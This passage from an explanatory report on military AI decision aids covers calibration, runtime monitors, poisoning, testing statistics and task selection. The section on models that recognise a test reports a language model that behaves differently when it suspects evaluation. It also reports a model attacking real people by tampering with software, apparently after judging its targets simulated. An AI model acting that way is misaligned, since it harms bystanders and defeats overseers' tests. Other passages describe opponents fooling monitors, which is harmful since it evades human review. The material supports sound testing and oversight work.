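| 60% | 1,000 | 0 | 123 (12.3%) |
| 75% | 900 | 100 | 83 (9.2%) |
| 90% | 700 | 300 | 33 (4.7%) |
| 95% | 500 | 500 | 13 (2.6%) |
| 99% | 300 | 700 | 3 (1.0%) |

Coverage is the share of cases that the software handles alone. Raising the threshold lowers both coverage and errors, but people have to check many more reports for each additional error avoided. Referring the first 100 reports to people removes 40 errors, or one for every two or three reports checked. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% refers another 200 reports and removes ten more errors, or one for every 20 checked. That much checking may be worthwhile for a missile warning but wasteful for a delivery schedule.

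The arithmetic assumes that the person does better than the software on the referred cases. Often a person will, because an analyst can telephone a unit or ask for another satellite pass. But if a case is hard for the software because the photograph is blurred, the analyst may do no better.

It also assumes that the scores are calibrated. A commander who accepts a 10% error rate and sets the threshold at 90% gets twice that rate from the overconfident tool in the earlier example. (People also tend to defer to a displayed figure, as Oktenli's *Military AI* describes, which makes a wrong one worse than none.)

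### When the data changes or an opponent interferes

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) mentions two common methods engineers can use to correct overconfident scores. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose the constant that best fits data kept out of training. A conformal procedure returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and makes the set large enough to contain the right answer in, for example, 95% of cases.

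Both methods rely on new cases resembling the ones that engineers held back. Calibration depends on both the system and its data, so a score that was accurate in the desert last year may be badly wrong in a forest this year. Something similar probably happened with the Air Force's experimental targeting program, whose stated confidence was far too high on data from a second sensor.

A lower base rate can also spoil calibration, even when every image looks familiar. Suppose an aid's 90% scores are right 90% of the time around a missile base, where one object in ten is a launcher. The odds of a launcher there start at 1 to 9, and an image scored at 90% raises them to 9 to 1, multiplying them by 81. In a province where one object in 1,000 is a launcher, the odds start at 1 to 999. The same evidence raises them only to 81 to 999, a probability of about 7.5%, but the aid still displays 90%. Engineers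 can correct the score with the same arithmetic if someone knows roughly how rare launchers are in the new area.

Changes caused by an opponent are harder to guard against than changes in the weather. An opponent can experiment on a similar model until it finds a disguise that produces a wrong answer with a high confidence score. Because the system refers only low-scoring cases to people, that answer escapes human review. The opponent can also scatter ambiguous decoys so that thousands of cases fall below the referral threshold and overwhelm the analysts. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes that such methods turn reliance on autonomy from an advantage into a vulnerability that an opponent can target. This conclusion applies equally to software that only advises.

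### Runtime monitors and simpler fallbacks

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that people struggle to verify a system's recommendations independently when time is short, so at least some of the checking has to be automatic.

The Department of Defense guidebook describes an arrangement called runtime assurance. A learned model, which performs well on average but sometimes fails badly, runs in parallel with a less capable model that is more dependable. A decision module examines each case as it arrives and chooses which model's output to use. The guidebook suggests four questions for it to consider:

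- Is the system in a state that was rare or unknown during training?
- Is the input outside the range of the examples used to train and test the model?
- Is the output outside the range of outputs seen during training?
- Would a very small change to the input change the output?

The first two require a detector of unfamiliar inputs. One common design converts each training image and each new image into a list of numbers that summarises its content. If a new image's list is too far from those of the nearest training images, the detector treats the image as unfamiliar. Engineers might set the cut-off so that the detector rejects one ordinary image in 20, then check how many images of a new kind it catches.

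The check on outputs can be crude. If an aid has never flagged more than 12 launchers in a valley and now flags 300, either the aid has failed or a war has started, and someone should look. To test whether small changes to the image change the model's answer, the module can brighten the image slightly or shift it by a pixel and run the model again. If the answer changes, operators should put little trust in it.

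This last check matters because a model can also fail on inputs that look ordinary, such as an image that closely resembles its training examples. Engineers know that an aircraft's behaviour changes sharply near the speed of sound. But for most learned models, according to the guidebook, no theory predicts where such changes occur, and unacceptable performance can occur intermittently throughout the range of inputs.

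A monitor's value depends heavily on the fallback, the second model that handles the cases the monitor rejects. Suppose the main model handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The monitor catches 40 of those errors but also rejects 95 correct answers, so 135 cases go to the fallback. If the fallback is right in 80% of them, it makes 27 errors, which brings the total to 37 with the 10 the monitor missed. If it is right in only 70%, the total is about 50. The military has then bought a monitor and a second model without reducing the number of errors, although the remaining errors may be less dangerous.

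Engineers developed runtime assurance for automatic controllers such as autopilots, where the fallback can be as simple as flying straight and level. No single fallback suits all decision aids. A route planner could fall back on a fixed rule, such as using only roads that engineers inspected that day. A tool that summarises reports could show the originals. For the launcher aid, the fallback is the analyst who receives the images it marks "not assessed". But it is hard to think of a simpler, more dependable program that could replace a tool for assessing a rival government's intentions, which is a good reason to be wary of building such a tool.

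A human fallback can run out of capacity. Suppose the launcher aid processes 1,000 images on a normal day and refers 50 to analysts, who have time for 200. On the first day of a war, smoke, bomb damage and new camouflage lead the monitor to correctly reject 600. The analysts can't check 400 of them, even though every component worked as designed. Planners should size the fallback for the worst day, or at least decide in advance which images analysts will check first.

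The two models can also fail together. If both use the same satellite feed and an opponent corrupts it, switching from one to the other does not help.

The guidebook acknowledges that runtime assurance makes testing considerably more complicated. Testers must verify that the monitor detects in real time when the main model is unreliable, that the system switches promptly to the fallback and back, and that the fallback performs adequately in the cases passed to it. They must also check for harmful interactions between the parts and confirm that the whole system works with the power and cooling available. If the fallback is a person, testers must also examine that person's attention, fatigue, response time and bias.

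### Poisoned data and emergent behaviour

A monitor that compares new inputs with the training data offers little protection against data poisoning, in which someone tampers with that data. Suppose a hostile contractor adds images of launchers with a certain pattern painted on the roof and labels them as lorries. The finished aid finds ordinary launchers as well as before and passes its tests, because no test image contains the pattern. In the field, it then overlooks launchers with the pattern, probably with high confidence.

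Staff can record who supplied each batch of data and have someone independent relabel a sample, but sampling alone is weak against a careful attacker. If 100 of 100,000 images are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 will contain one poisoned image on average, and has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none.

Another approach is to inspect the finished model. Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable Artificial Intelligence and International Security* describes two programmes at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services. TrojAI aimed to build software that could identify models trained on poisoned data, for instance by searching for a small pattern that changes many of a model's answers. SAILS aimed to stop attackers from discovering sensitive training data. The roundtable still judged the threat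 widespread and expected it to grow as models became more complex and used more data.

Detecting tampering can also cause problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024) drew on interviews, panels and a table-top exercise about AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It lists decision paralysis and inadvertent escalation among the possible effects of poisoning. An alarm that shows only "data compromised" could easily contribute to the paralysis, so it should also identify the affected batch and the outputs that depended on it.

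Emergent behaviour is the hardest of these faults to detect, because people cannot write checks for behaviour they have not imagined. For example, one tool might send ammunition convoys down the quietest road, while another, which rates roads for safety, treats heavy traffic as a sign of danger. The first tool fills the northern road with lorries, the second downgrades it, and the next day every convoy goes south. Then the same thing happens in reverse. The shells keep arriving late, even though each recommendation looks sensible.

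Staff can catch such a fault without having to predict its cause by monitoring results over time, such as delivery times or the share of convoys that change route, and setting limits on them. However, a pattern takes days to show. That delay may be acceptable for supply, but it makes the method useless for a warning system that must be right the first time.

### Confidence stated by language models

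A language model will reply with a number when asked how confident it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* argues that the model has learned how people express confidence, which differs from how often they are right when they express it. The paper advocates a rival kind of model, which may bias its criticism, but experiments support much of what it claims.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strong positive relationship between stated confidence and accuracy. But on a question set with four levels of difficulty, overconfidence grew as the questions became harder. The stated figures were also often round numbers. Even for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, 61% were multiples of five. A headquarters that sets its confidence threshold at 93% instead of 91% may therefore change very little.

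Small models' confidence scores are much less reliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output near-maximum confidence scores more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Models of this size are attractive for a field headquarters because they run on modest hardware.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared 15 larger models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who picked one of the four options at random and always stated 25% confidence would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access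 and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, although it was among the newer models.

The exact ranking matters little now, because newer models have overtaken all 15 and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence scores fell either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions. A referral threshold would have let many of those mistakes through.

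A model's stated confidence may also poorly reflect the information it contains about its own accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal activity, but this signal was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting the output to match the internal signal substantially reduced calibration error. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components and improved calibration by intervening on them.

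These repairs need access to the inside of the model, which companies that sell models as an online service often withhold. A military buyer could ask for that access in the contract. Without it, staff can ask the model the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. This takes more computing time and won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

### How often current models guess

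Staff also need to know what a model does when it lacks the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It calculates the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or left unanswered. The firm calls this share the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" is a fair description.

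The leading models' rates differ widely. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% and 59% for two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra.

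A high rate does not necessarily mean many wrong answers, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. From these figures one can work out roughly what happens to every 100 questions:

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate |
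|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

Fable 5.2 guesses at a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. Argon gives the fewest wrong answers but leaves half the questions without a full answer. The referral table shows the same tradeoff between coverage and error. Argon may be the better choice if an analyst can look up what the model leaves out. An officer working alone with no other source might prefer Fable, but would have to remember that about one in eight of its answers is wrong.

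When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience*, the two most accurate models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, got only 39% of the questions right and had guessing rates of 64% and 81%. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the old and new figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a leading model can now achieve a low guessing rate, and a buyer can reasonably ask for one.

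These rates are a poor guide to how a model would perform in a headquarters. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics, with no military category. They test recall of facts with settled answers, whereas a staff tool mostly works from supplied reports, some of them stale or contradictory. The test also has no adversary trying to plant false answers. The rates count only whether a model answered, not how confident it was. A model that guesses often but gives its guesses 20% confidence could be quite safe with a referral threshold in place.

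The rate depends on the effort setting as well as the model. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort and 11% on high. A headquarters that picks a model for its low rate and then raises the effort for harder work may lose some of that advantage.

A more relevant test would use the headquarters' own material. Staff could give the model 40 overnight reports, ask which unit holds a bridge that none of them mentions, and count how often it names a unit.

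## Testing whether a system has the required properties

The US Air Force has tested aircraft and weapons rigorously for more than 70 years, but until recently it had no comparable routine for AI. The National Academies committee study *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force relied on methods improvised for each project. It had no standard way to measure how well people and AI worked together, and testers struggled to determine which requirements to test against.

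An aircraft normally passes developmental testing, then operational testing, and then enters service, going back a step if it fails. The study's third chapter, *Test and Evaluation of DAF [Department of the Air Force] AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), concluded that this sequence does not work for AI. A model in service is certain to meet conditions that its training data lacked, so someone has to keep retraining and retesting it. One speaker told the committee that testers were "not classically trained to do this".

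The Department of Defense has since written much of the missing guidance. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced a set of testing frameworks in May 2024. The department published a manual for operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in December 2024 and a guidebook for developmental testing in February 2025. It added a manual on cyber testing in March 2026, according to Jamison's *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026). The Air Force's test pilot school has run its first course on testing AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

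None of this proves that testers now follow the guidance. Deadlines for rapid deployment and cuts to testing offices make it harder to follow. The operational manual, like the guidebook, leaves generative AI, including language models, for a later update.

### From the bare model to a realistic mission

CDAO's frameworks cover four areas of testing: the model alone, the model within a larger system, the system with its users, and the whole in a realistic mission. These areas overlap, and testers who find a problem in one often have to return to another. The launcher aid, a hypothetical tool that flags missile launchers in satellite images, can illustrate all four.

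Tests of the model alone need only images and a computer. Engineers set aside some labelled images before training, then measure how many launchers the model finds in them, how many other objects it flags, and how quickly both figures worsen as the images get hazier. The operational manual requires a further set of images that the developers never see, including some unlike anything in the training data. Testers can also run checks that need no labels. For example, an image rotated 90 degrees still contains the same launchers, so the model should flag the same objects.

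Testing the bare model is the best way to catch one that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a model might learn to look for concrete pads because nearly every launcher in its training images stands on one. Analysts would see correct flags until the launchers moved into a forest. A tester with the bare model can find the problem in minutes by editing images to put a launcher on grass and a lorry on a pad.

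It also helps to check what the contract rewards. In an example from the Department of Defense guidebook, developers are rewarded for detecting chemical attacks, so they may train a detector that raises too many false alarms for a real mission.

Next, engineers connect the model to the real satellite feed, the headquarters' computers and the mapping software. Testers measure whether the detection rate drops, how long a flag takes to reach the map, and whether it appears in the right place. Faults can appear at this stage even if the model hasn't got worse. The feed may compress images so much that small details are lost. Engineers may have to shrink the model to fit a smaller computer, which can change some of its answers. The mapping software may expect coordinates in another format and show every launcher 200 metres from its true position. CDAO recommends connecting the components step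 by step and testing at each step, which makes it much easier to tell which component caused a drop in performance.

Tests with users measure the analysts as well as the software. CDAO lists 13 matters to examine, including whether users can predict what the system will do, know where it stops working, and rely on it more than its performance justifies. A tester might pause the exercise and have analysts mark the launchers on a blank map, because asking them how well they understand the situation is not enough. The test should use ordinary analysts, because engineers or a hand-picked "golden" crew would probably do better than the people who will use the aid in a war.

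A typical fault at this stage is in the display. If the map shows areas marked "not assessed" the same way as areas with no launchers, analysts will take both for safe, even though the model met the requirement. Some things remain hard to measure. For example, CDAO found no off-the-shelf measure of how a system's explanations affect its users.

Users may also reject a system that performs well. Josh Wallin of CNAS told Air & Space Forces Magazine about an experimental dogfighting program from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's research agency. The program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. But when engineers put it in a real aircraft, the test pilots kept switching it off because of the same novel manoeuvres that had excited people in the simulator. A planning staff might likewise reject an aid whose best plans look odd.

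In a realistic mission, testers measure whether aircraft stay away from launchers rather than how many launchers the aid finds. They might compare the routes a staff plans with and without the aid while an opposing team moves its launchers and sets out decoys. CDAO recommends some free play, in which nobody scripts the moves, because it is more likely to reveal unplanned interactions. For instance, analysts may point the satellites at places where the aid has already flagged something. Other places then get fewer images and fewer flags, so they look safer than they are. This could happen even if the model, the software and the analysts had all passed their own tests. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) says more generally that technical measures of a system and its parts may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations.

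### Why nobody can test everything

A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of those images are meaningless noise, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test.

Testers of ordinary machines have the same problem and use shortcuts to get around it. The guidebook gives five reasons why full testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and together these rule out most of the shortcuts. The first is the number of variables, as with the pixels. The others are that models are sensitive to small changes, opaque, heavily dependent on their training data, and unpredictable in practice.

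The most common shortcut is to test a few points and estimate the results between them. A gunner who knows where shells land at two elevations can estimate where they will land at an elevation in between, because the result changes smoothly. But a learned model may find launchers with the sun at 30 degrees and at 50 degrees, yet miss them at 41 because of how the shadows fall. According to the guidebook, standard statistical test plans therefore tend to overestimate how predictable such a system is.

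Testers can read the code of hand-written software and test just below and just above any value at which a rule changes. They cannot choose test values this way for an opaque model, because it has no such rules to read.

Testers also can't safely borrow results from a similar model, because what a model does depends heavily on its training data. The operational manual adds that repeated training on the same data may produce different models. Because a model's errors don't follow a predictable statistical pattern, testers can infer little about the worst case from a good average. For example, an aid that usually locates launchers to within ten metres may occasionally be wrong by 50 kilometres.

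Testers need to measure average and worst-case performance separately, usually with different methods. They also have to work quickly, since a model may change before they finish.

### What a run of successes proves

For average performance, testers can take a random sample and calculate what it shows. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

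*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time, testers need 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1%, they need 2,995. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. The 95% means that a system that did fail 1% of the time would get through 299 trials without a failure only about once in 20 attempts.

Even a system that fails only 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Testers can permit one failure, but then they need 473 trials to support the same claim. They should choose the number of permitted failures in advance, because otherwise they may be tempted to keep adding trials until the result looks acceptable.

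A computer can process 2,995 test images in a morning, but running 2,995 realistic staff exercises at one a day would take more than eight years. No military will do that, so any claim of a very low failure rate for a whole headquarters must rest partly on simulation. CNAS wants the department to give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that they don't each build their own. According to the guidebook, CDAO considered simulations not yet ready for mission-realistic testing of AI. Until they are, officials should be suspicious of a figure like "99.9% reliable" for any system that includes people.

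The trials must also be independent. A test set of 300 images might show 30 launcher sites ten times each. If the aid either recognises a site every time or misses it every time, the testers have run only 30 independent trials. Thirty successes show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

The same limit applies to each condition, so 30 images from cloudy days can show only that the failure rate under cloud is below about 10%. An average is also valid in war only if conditions occur about as often as they did in the test. An opponent who learns that the aid performs poorly under cloud will move launchers on cloudy days.

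Finally, a test result applies only to the version that was tested. A new image feed or a reworded instruction to a language model can change the system's answers even without retraining. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an inadequate system will pass by chance. If a contractor submits ten versions, each of which fails 1% of the time, and testers give each one 299 fresh trials, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The contractor may sincerely believe that the version that passed fixed a problem.

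### Retesting after a change

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told an audience that AI updates may come in "hours and days, not months and years", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Older command software received an upgrade every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. Shanahan suggested that in wartime some testing might have to move down to individual units, perhaps with specially qualified people wearing a patch to show their qualification.

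The usual response to an update is regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to see whether anything has become worse. A single score is not enough, because it can improve even when the new version makes errors the old one didn't. Suppose the old launcher aid missed 50 of 1,000 launchers and the new one misses 35, but 20 of those 35 are launchers the old version found. Analysts who had learned where the old aid was weak would then check the wrong images, so testers should compare the versions image by image and tell users what has changed.

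Tests also become less reliable with reuse. Once developers know which images a model got wrong, they can train the next version on similar ones, and the score rises faster than real performance. To prevent this, the operational manual requires testers to withhold a set of test data from the developers and recommends expanding that set over time. A "trusted agent" helps to maintain it.

A system's performance can decline even when its software hasn't changed, for example because an opponent paints its launchers a new colour or dust settles on a lens. No update would then prompt a retest, so the operational manual requires a monitoring plan and criteria for triggering new tests after a system enters service. For the launcher aid, one trigger might be a month in which analysts reject twice as many flags as usual. Under the manual, testers should also support ways to return to an earlier version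 if problems appear.

Testing depends on collecting the right data. The National Academies committee noted that when a system fails, it has to record its sensor data, and that data has to reach people who can retrain the model. Many commercial tools are designed for a fast, constant network connection. A headquarters near the front may have neither that connection nor anyone trained to retest a model. The committee knew of no off-the-shelf product that met the Air Force's needs.

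### Searching for the worst case

Random trials often miss rare failures, so testers also look for them deliberately. In adversarial testing, testers act as an opponent would. The operational manual's section on survivability testing calls for data poisoning and attempts to deceive a system's sensors or extract information from the system.

Software can automate part of the search. It starts with an image in which the aid finds a launcher, then makes many slightly different copies by changing the angle, the light or the camouflage. It keeps the copy that lowers the aid's confidence the most and alters that one again. After several hundred rounds, the aid may miss the launcher even though a person can still see it easily. Because each result guides the next test, this method finds weak spots that a fixed test plan would probably miss. According to the guidebook, these tools need an approved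 simulated environment.

A search of this kind does not measure the failure rate, because the searchers look only where failures are likely. For example, ten failures in 1,000 attempts do not mean that the aid fails 1% of the time. Finding no failures is reassuring only if the searchers were skilled and had enough time.

Formal methods use mathematical proof, so they can sometimes establish a property more firmly than any number of trials could. For example, a very simple model might calculate a score of 2*x* − *y* from two measurements and flag the object if the score is above 0.5. If haze can leave *x* anywhere between 0.5 and 0.6, and *y* anywhere between 0.2 and 0.3, the lowest possible score is (2 × 0.5) − 0.3 = 0.7. The model will therefore flag the object however the haze changes the measurements within those limits.

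A real model contains millions of such steps. Software can carry the ranges through all of them, but the ranges tend to widen and may become too wide to prove anything. A proof also covers only the changes that someone specified. For example, a proof that a 2% change in brightness can't hide a launcher doesn't cover what happens if the crew throws a tarpaulin over it. The guidebook sensibly presents formal methods as a complement to physical testing.

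Proofs, like the repairs to overconfident language models, require access to a model's inner workings. The guidebook warns that in standard contracts, "data" may not cover training data and "software" may not cover the model itself. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) likewise argues that many commercial and academic test methods suit defence programmes poorly because in those programmes one organisation builds the system and another tests it. The operational manual now tells programme managers to secure testers' access to training data and technical specifications.

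### Models that recognise a test

These methods assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. This is reasonable for an image detector, which treats the same image the same way in both settings, but a language model may pick up clues that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) contrasts it with evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

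Some models now very often consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Alignment evaluations check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, and the model considered that it might be in one in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

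A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour. This gap is serious because without that estimate nobody knows how far to discount a good result.

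Failure-free trials could be much weaker evidence if a model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a language model passes 299 trials on whether it stays within its permitted uses, but recognises 96% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 12 trials bear on how it acts when it suspects nothing. Twelve passes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in that situation is below about 22%, whereas 299 would show that it is below about 1%. This is a worst case. The 96% comes from a different kind of test, and a model might behave just as well when it suspects nothing. Awareness probably matters less when testing whether a summary has the right casualty figures than when testing whether the model obeys a rule.

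Bad behaviour in a test counts against a model even if the model thought the situation was simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they would use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model's reasoning about simulation.

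Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. A military buyer would have the same doubt about these results.

A language model in a military headquarters may mistake a real crisis for an exercise, because staffs rehearse invasions and missile attacks far more often than they experience them. This mistake could be especially dangerous there. A model that is careless about deaths in simulations could act the same way when real lives are at stake.

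To reduce the risk that a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test, testers can give it the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible, and compare the results. They can also build trials from real message traffic, or run the model alongside a working staff without showing anyone its output. This last method costs little and gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but it can't show how the model would behave once people act on its advice.

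### Putting the evidence together

By now the testers of even a modest system have detection rates, integration logs, observations of analysts, exercise reports and perhaps a few proofs. An assurance case organises this material into an argument. It starts with a claim about safety, divides it into smaller claims and ties each of them to evidence. For the launcher aid, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to help plan flight routes in one named region. Part of the case could look like this:

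| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds at least 95% of launchers in the stated conditions | Trials on images that the developers never saw | Retraining, or a leak of the test images |
| Correct flags reach the planners' map within ten minutes | Tests on the headquarters' own computers | A change to the satellite feed or the map software |
| Analysts check the images marked "not assessed" | Observation of 12 ordinary analysts at the end of a shift | A new display, or a much heavier workload |
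| Planners keep aircraft further from launchers with the aid than without it | Two free-play exercises | Camouflage that the opposing team did not try |

The last column makes the case useful after approval. When a contractor delivers a retrained model, the testers can see at once that the evidence for the first claim has expired. They must then check whether the other claims still hold. For example, if the new model marks fewer images "not assessed", analysts may check fewer images, so part of the third test may also need repeating.

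US safety officials use assurance cases and developmental test data to decide whether service personnel may take part in an operational test. A reviewer should look for missing claims as well as weak evidence. The table has no claim about what happens if an opponent corrupts the satellite feed, and the main claim doesn't follow without one. People who want a system approved are unlikely to point out such a gap, so someone outside the programme should review the case. That person would probably also notice that two exercises are weak evidence for the claim that matters most to the pilots.

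## Choosing which questions to give to AI

Under the second measure in Hoffman and Kim's CSET brief, software handles narrow questions and people handle problems such as judging an adversary's intent. To apply it, officers break a decision into the questions it depends on, then decide whether each should be answered by software, by a person with software's help, or by a person alone. Many of a headquarters' questions fall between a simple count and a judgment of a rival's intentions, so the staff needs a way to classify them.

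### What makes intent hard to read

Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys well-understood physical laws. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, contrast this with predicting what people will do. Even weather forecasters, who have physical laws, many instruments and long records, can make reliable forecasts only about a week ahead. Analysts can't measure a rival leader's thoughts and see only the leader's words and actions, both of which may be meant to mislead them.

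The leader may also not have decided yet. Suppose a president masses troops to win concessions and will invade only if the talks fail. On the first day of talks, there is no settled fact about the invasion for anyone to discover. Unlike a count of tanks, a forecast of war could also affect what it describes. It could help cause a war if it leads the neighbour to mobilise and the talks collapse.

Analysts usually consider both an opponent's doctrine and its recent behaviour. Machine learning relies heavily on recent behaviour, and *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* warns that conclusions from such evidence are never entirely certain, even when experience suggests otherwise. Ten exercises that ended peacefully are some evidence that the eleventh will too, but an opponent planning a surprise attack would want its neighbours to believe this.

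### The CSET framework

Probasco and colleagues offer commanders a framework that covers a system's scope, its data, and how people and the system work together.

A commander should ask which uses of an AI system are appropriate. Probasco and colleagues surveyed mostly American products and grouped the advertised tasks under situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. The tasks range from mapping friendly and enemy forces to forecasting popular uprisings, and several products claim to do all three kinds. Approving a product can therefore mean approving it for very different questions, which is a good reason to assess each task separately instead of the product as a whole. They want extra scrutiny for any system that makes predictions, unless it relies on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data.

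Whether to give a question to AI depends partly on whether the training data supports the system's conclusions. A tool that predicts uprisings may have millions of social media posts to learn from but at most a few hundred uprisings. Engineers can sometimes fill such gaps with simulated data. This works fairly well for tanks and ships, because engineers understand the mechanics and can check the simulation against real equipment. It may not work for political choices, because nobody understands the mechanism well enough to simulate it.

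The third part concerns who reads the output, because whether AI may be used for a task can depend on the reader. A language model's summary may be safe with a trained intelligence officer, who can spot a missing indicator or an invented fact. Probasco and colleagues would not give the same tool to a senior commander who lacks that background.

They also want commanders to decide when, where and in what context a system may run, and to be able to withdraw it as conditions change. Their model is the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that defends ships against missiles. It can fire autonomously, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions, following a well-known protocol.

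The framework is deliberately simple. It tells a commander what to worry about, but leaves open which worries should rule a task out.

### Six questions for sorting tasks

A staff could turn those worries into six questions about each task:

- Is there plenty of data from similar situations?
- Can someone find out whether the answer was right?
- Do today's conditions still resemble those in the data?
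- How easily could an opponent manipulate the answer?
- Is there time to catch a mistake before anyone acts on it?
- Can the military undo the harm if nobody catches it?

A large amount of data doesn't help if the world has changed since it was collected. Probasco and colleagues recall that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Habits change faster in war, and an opponent will change some of them deliberately.

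Questions given to AI need answers that can be checked. Probasco and colleagues retell Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. The prophecy would have been right whichever side lost, so it gave him no information about his chances. A tool's report of "elevated risk of hostile action" has the same defect unless someone specifies which action, by when, and how likely it is.

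A tool whose answers cannot be checked can still be useful for other purposes. According to Probasco and colleagues, few combat models that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated, yet militaries keep using them because they help staff structure decisions and challenge assumptions. This use becomes dangerous when staff treat a model's output as a finding.

The questions about data, checking, conditions and manipulation concern how often the software will be wrong and whether anyone will know. Time and reversibility determine how much a mistake costs. A rough formula combines them:

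expected harm per use = *e* × *m* × *h*

Here *e* is the chance that the output is wrong, *m* is the chance that nobody catches the error in time, and *h* is the harm it then does. Suppose a delivery forecast is wrong 10% of the time, the staff misses one error in five, and each missed error wastes one lorry trip. The expected harm is 0.02 trips per use. Now suppose an attack warning tool is wrong 1% of the time, and the staff, with only minutes to respond, misses nine errors in ten. If each missed error does as much harm as 10,000 wasted trips, a low estimate for an accidental war, the expected harm is 90 trips per use. That is 4,500 times the expected harm of the forecast, even though the warning tool is wrong only a tenth as often.

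The formula also shows why a staff shouldn't simply add up good answers to the six questions. If nobody can check the output, nobody can estimate *e*, even with ample data and quiet conditions. In that case, software should at most offer suggestions that a person can ignore without consequence.

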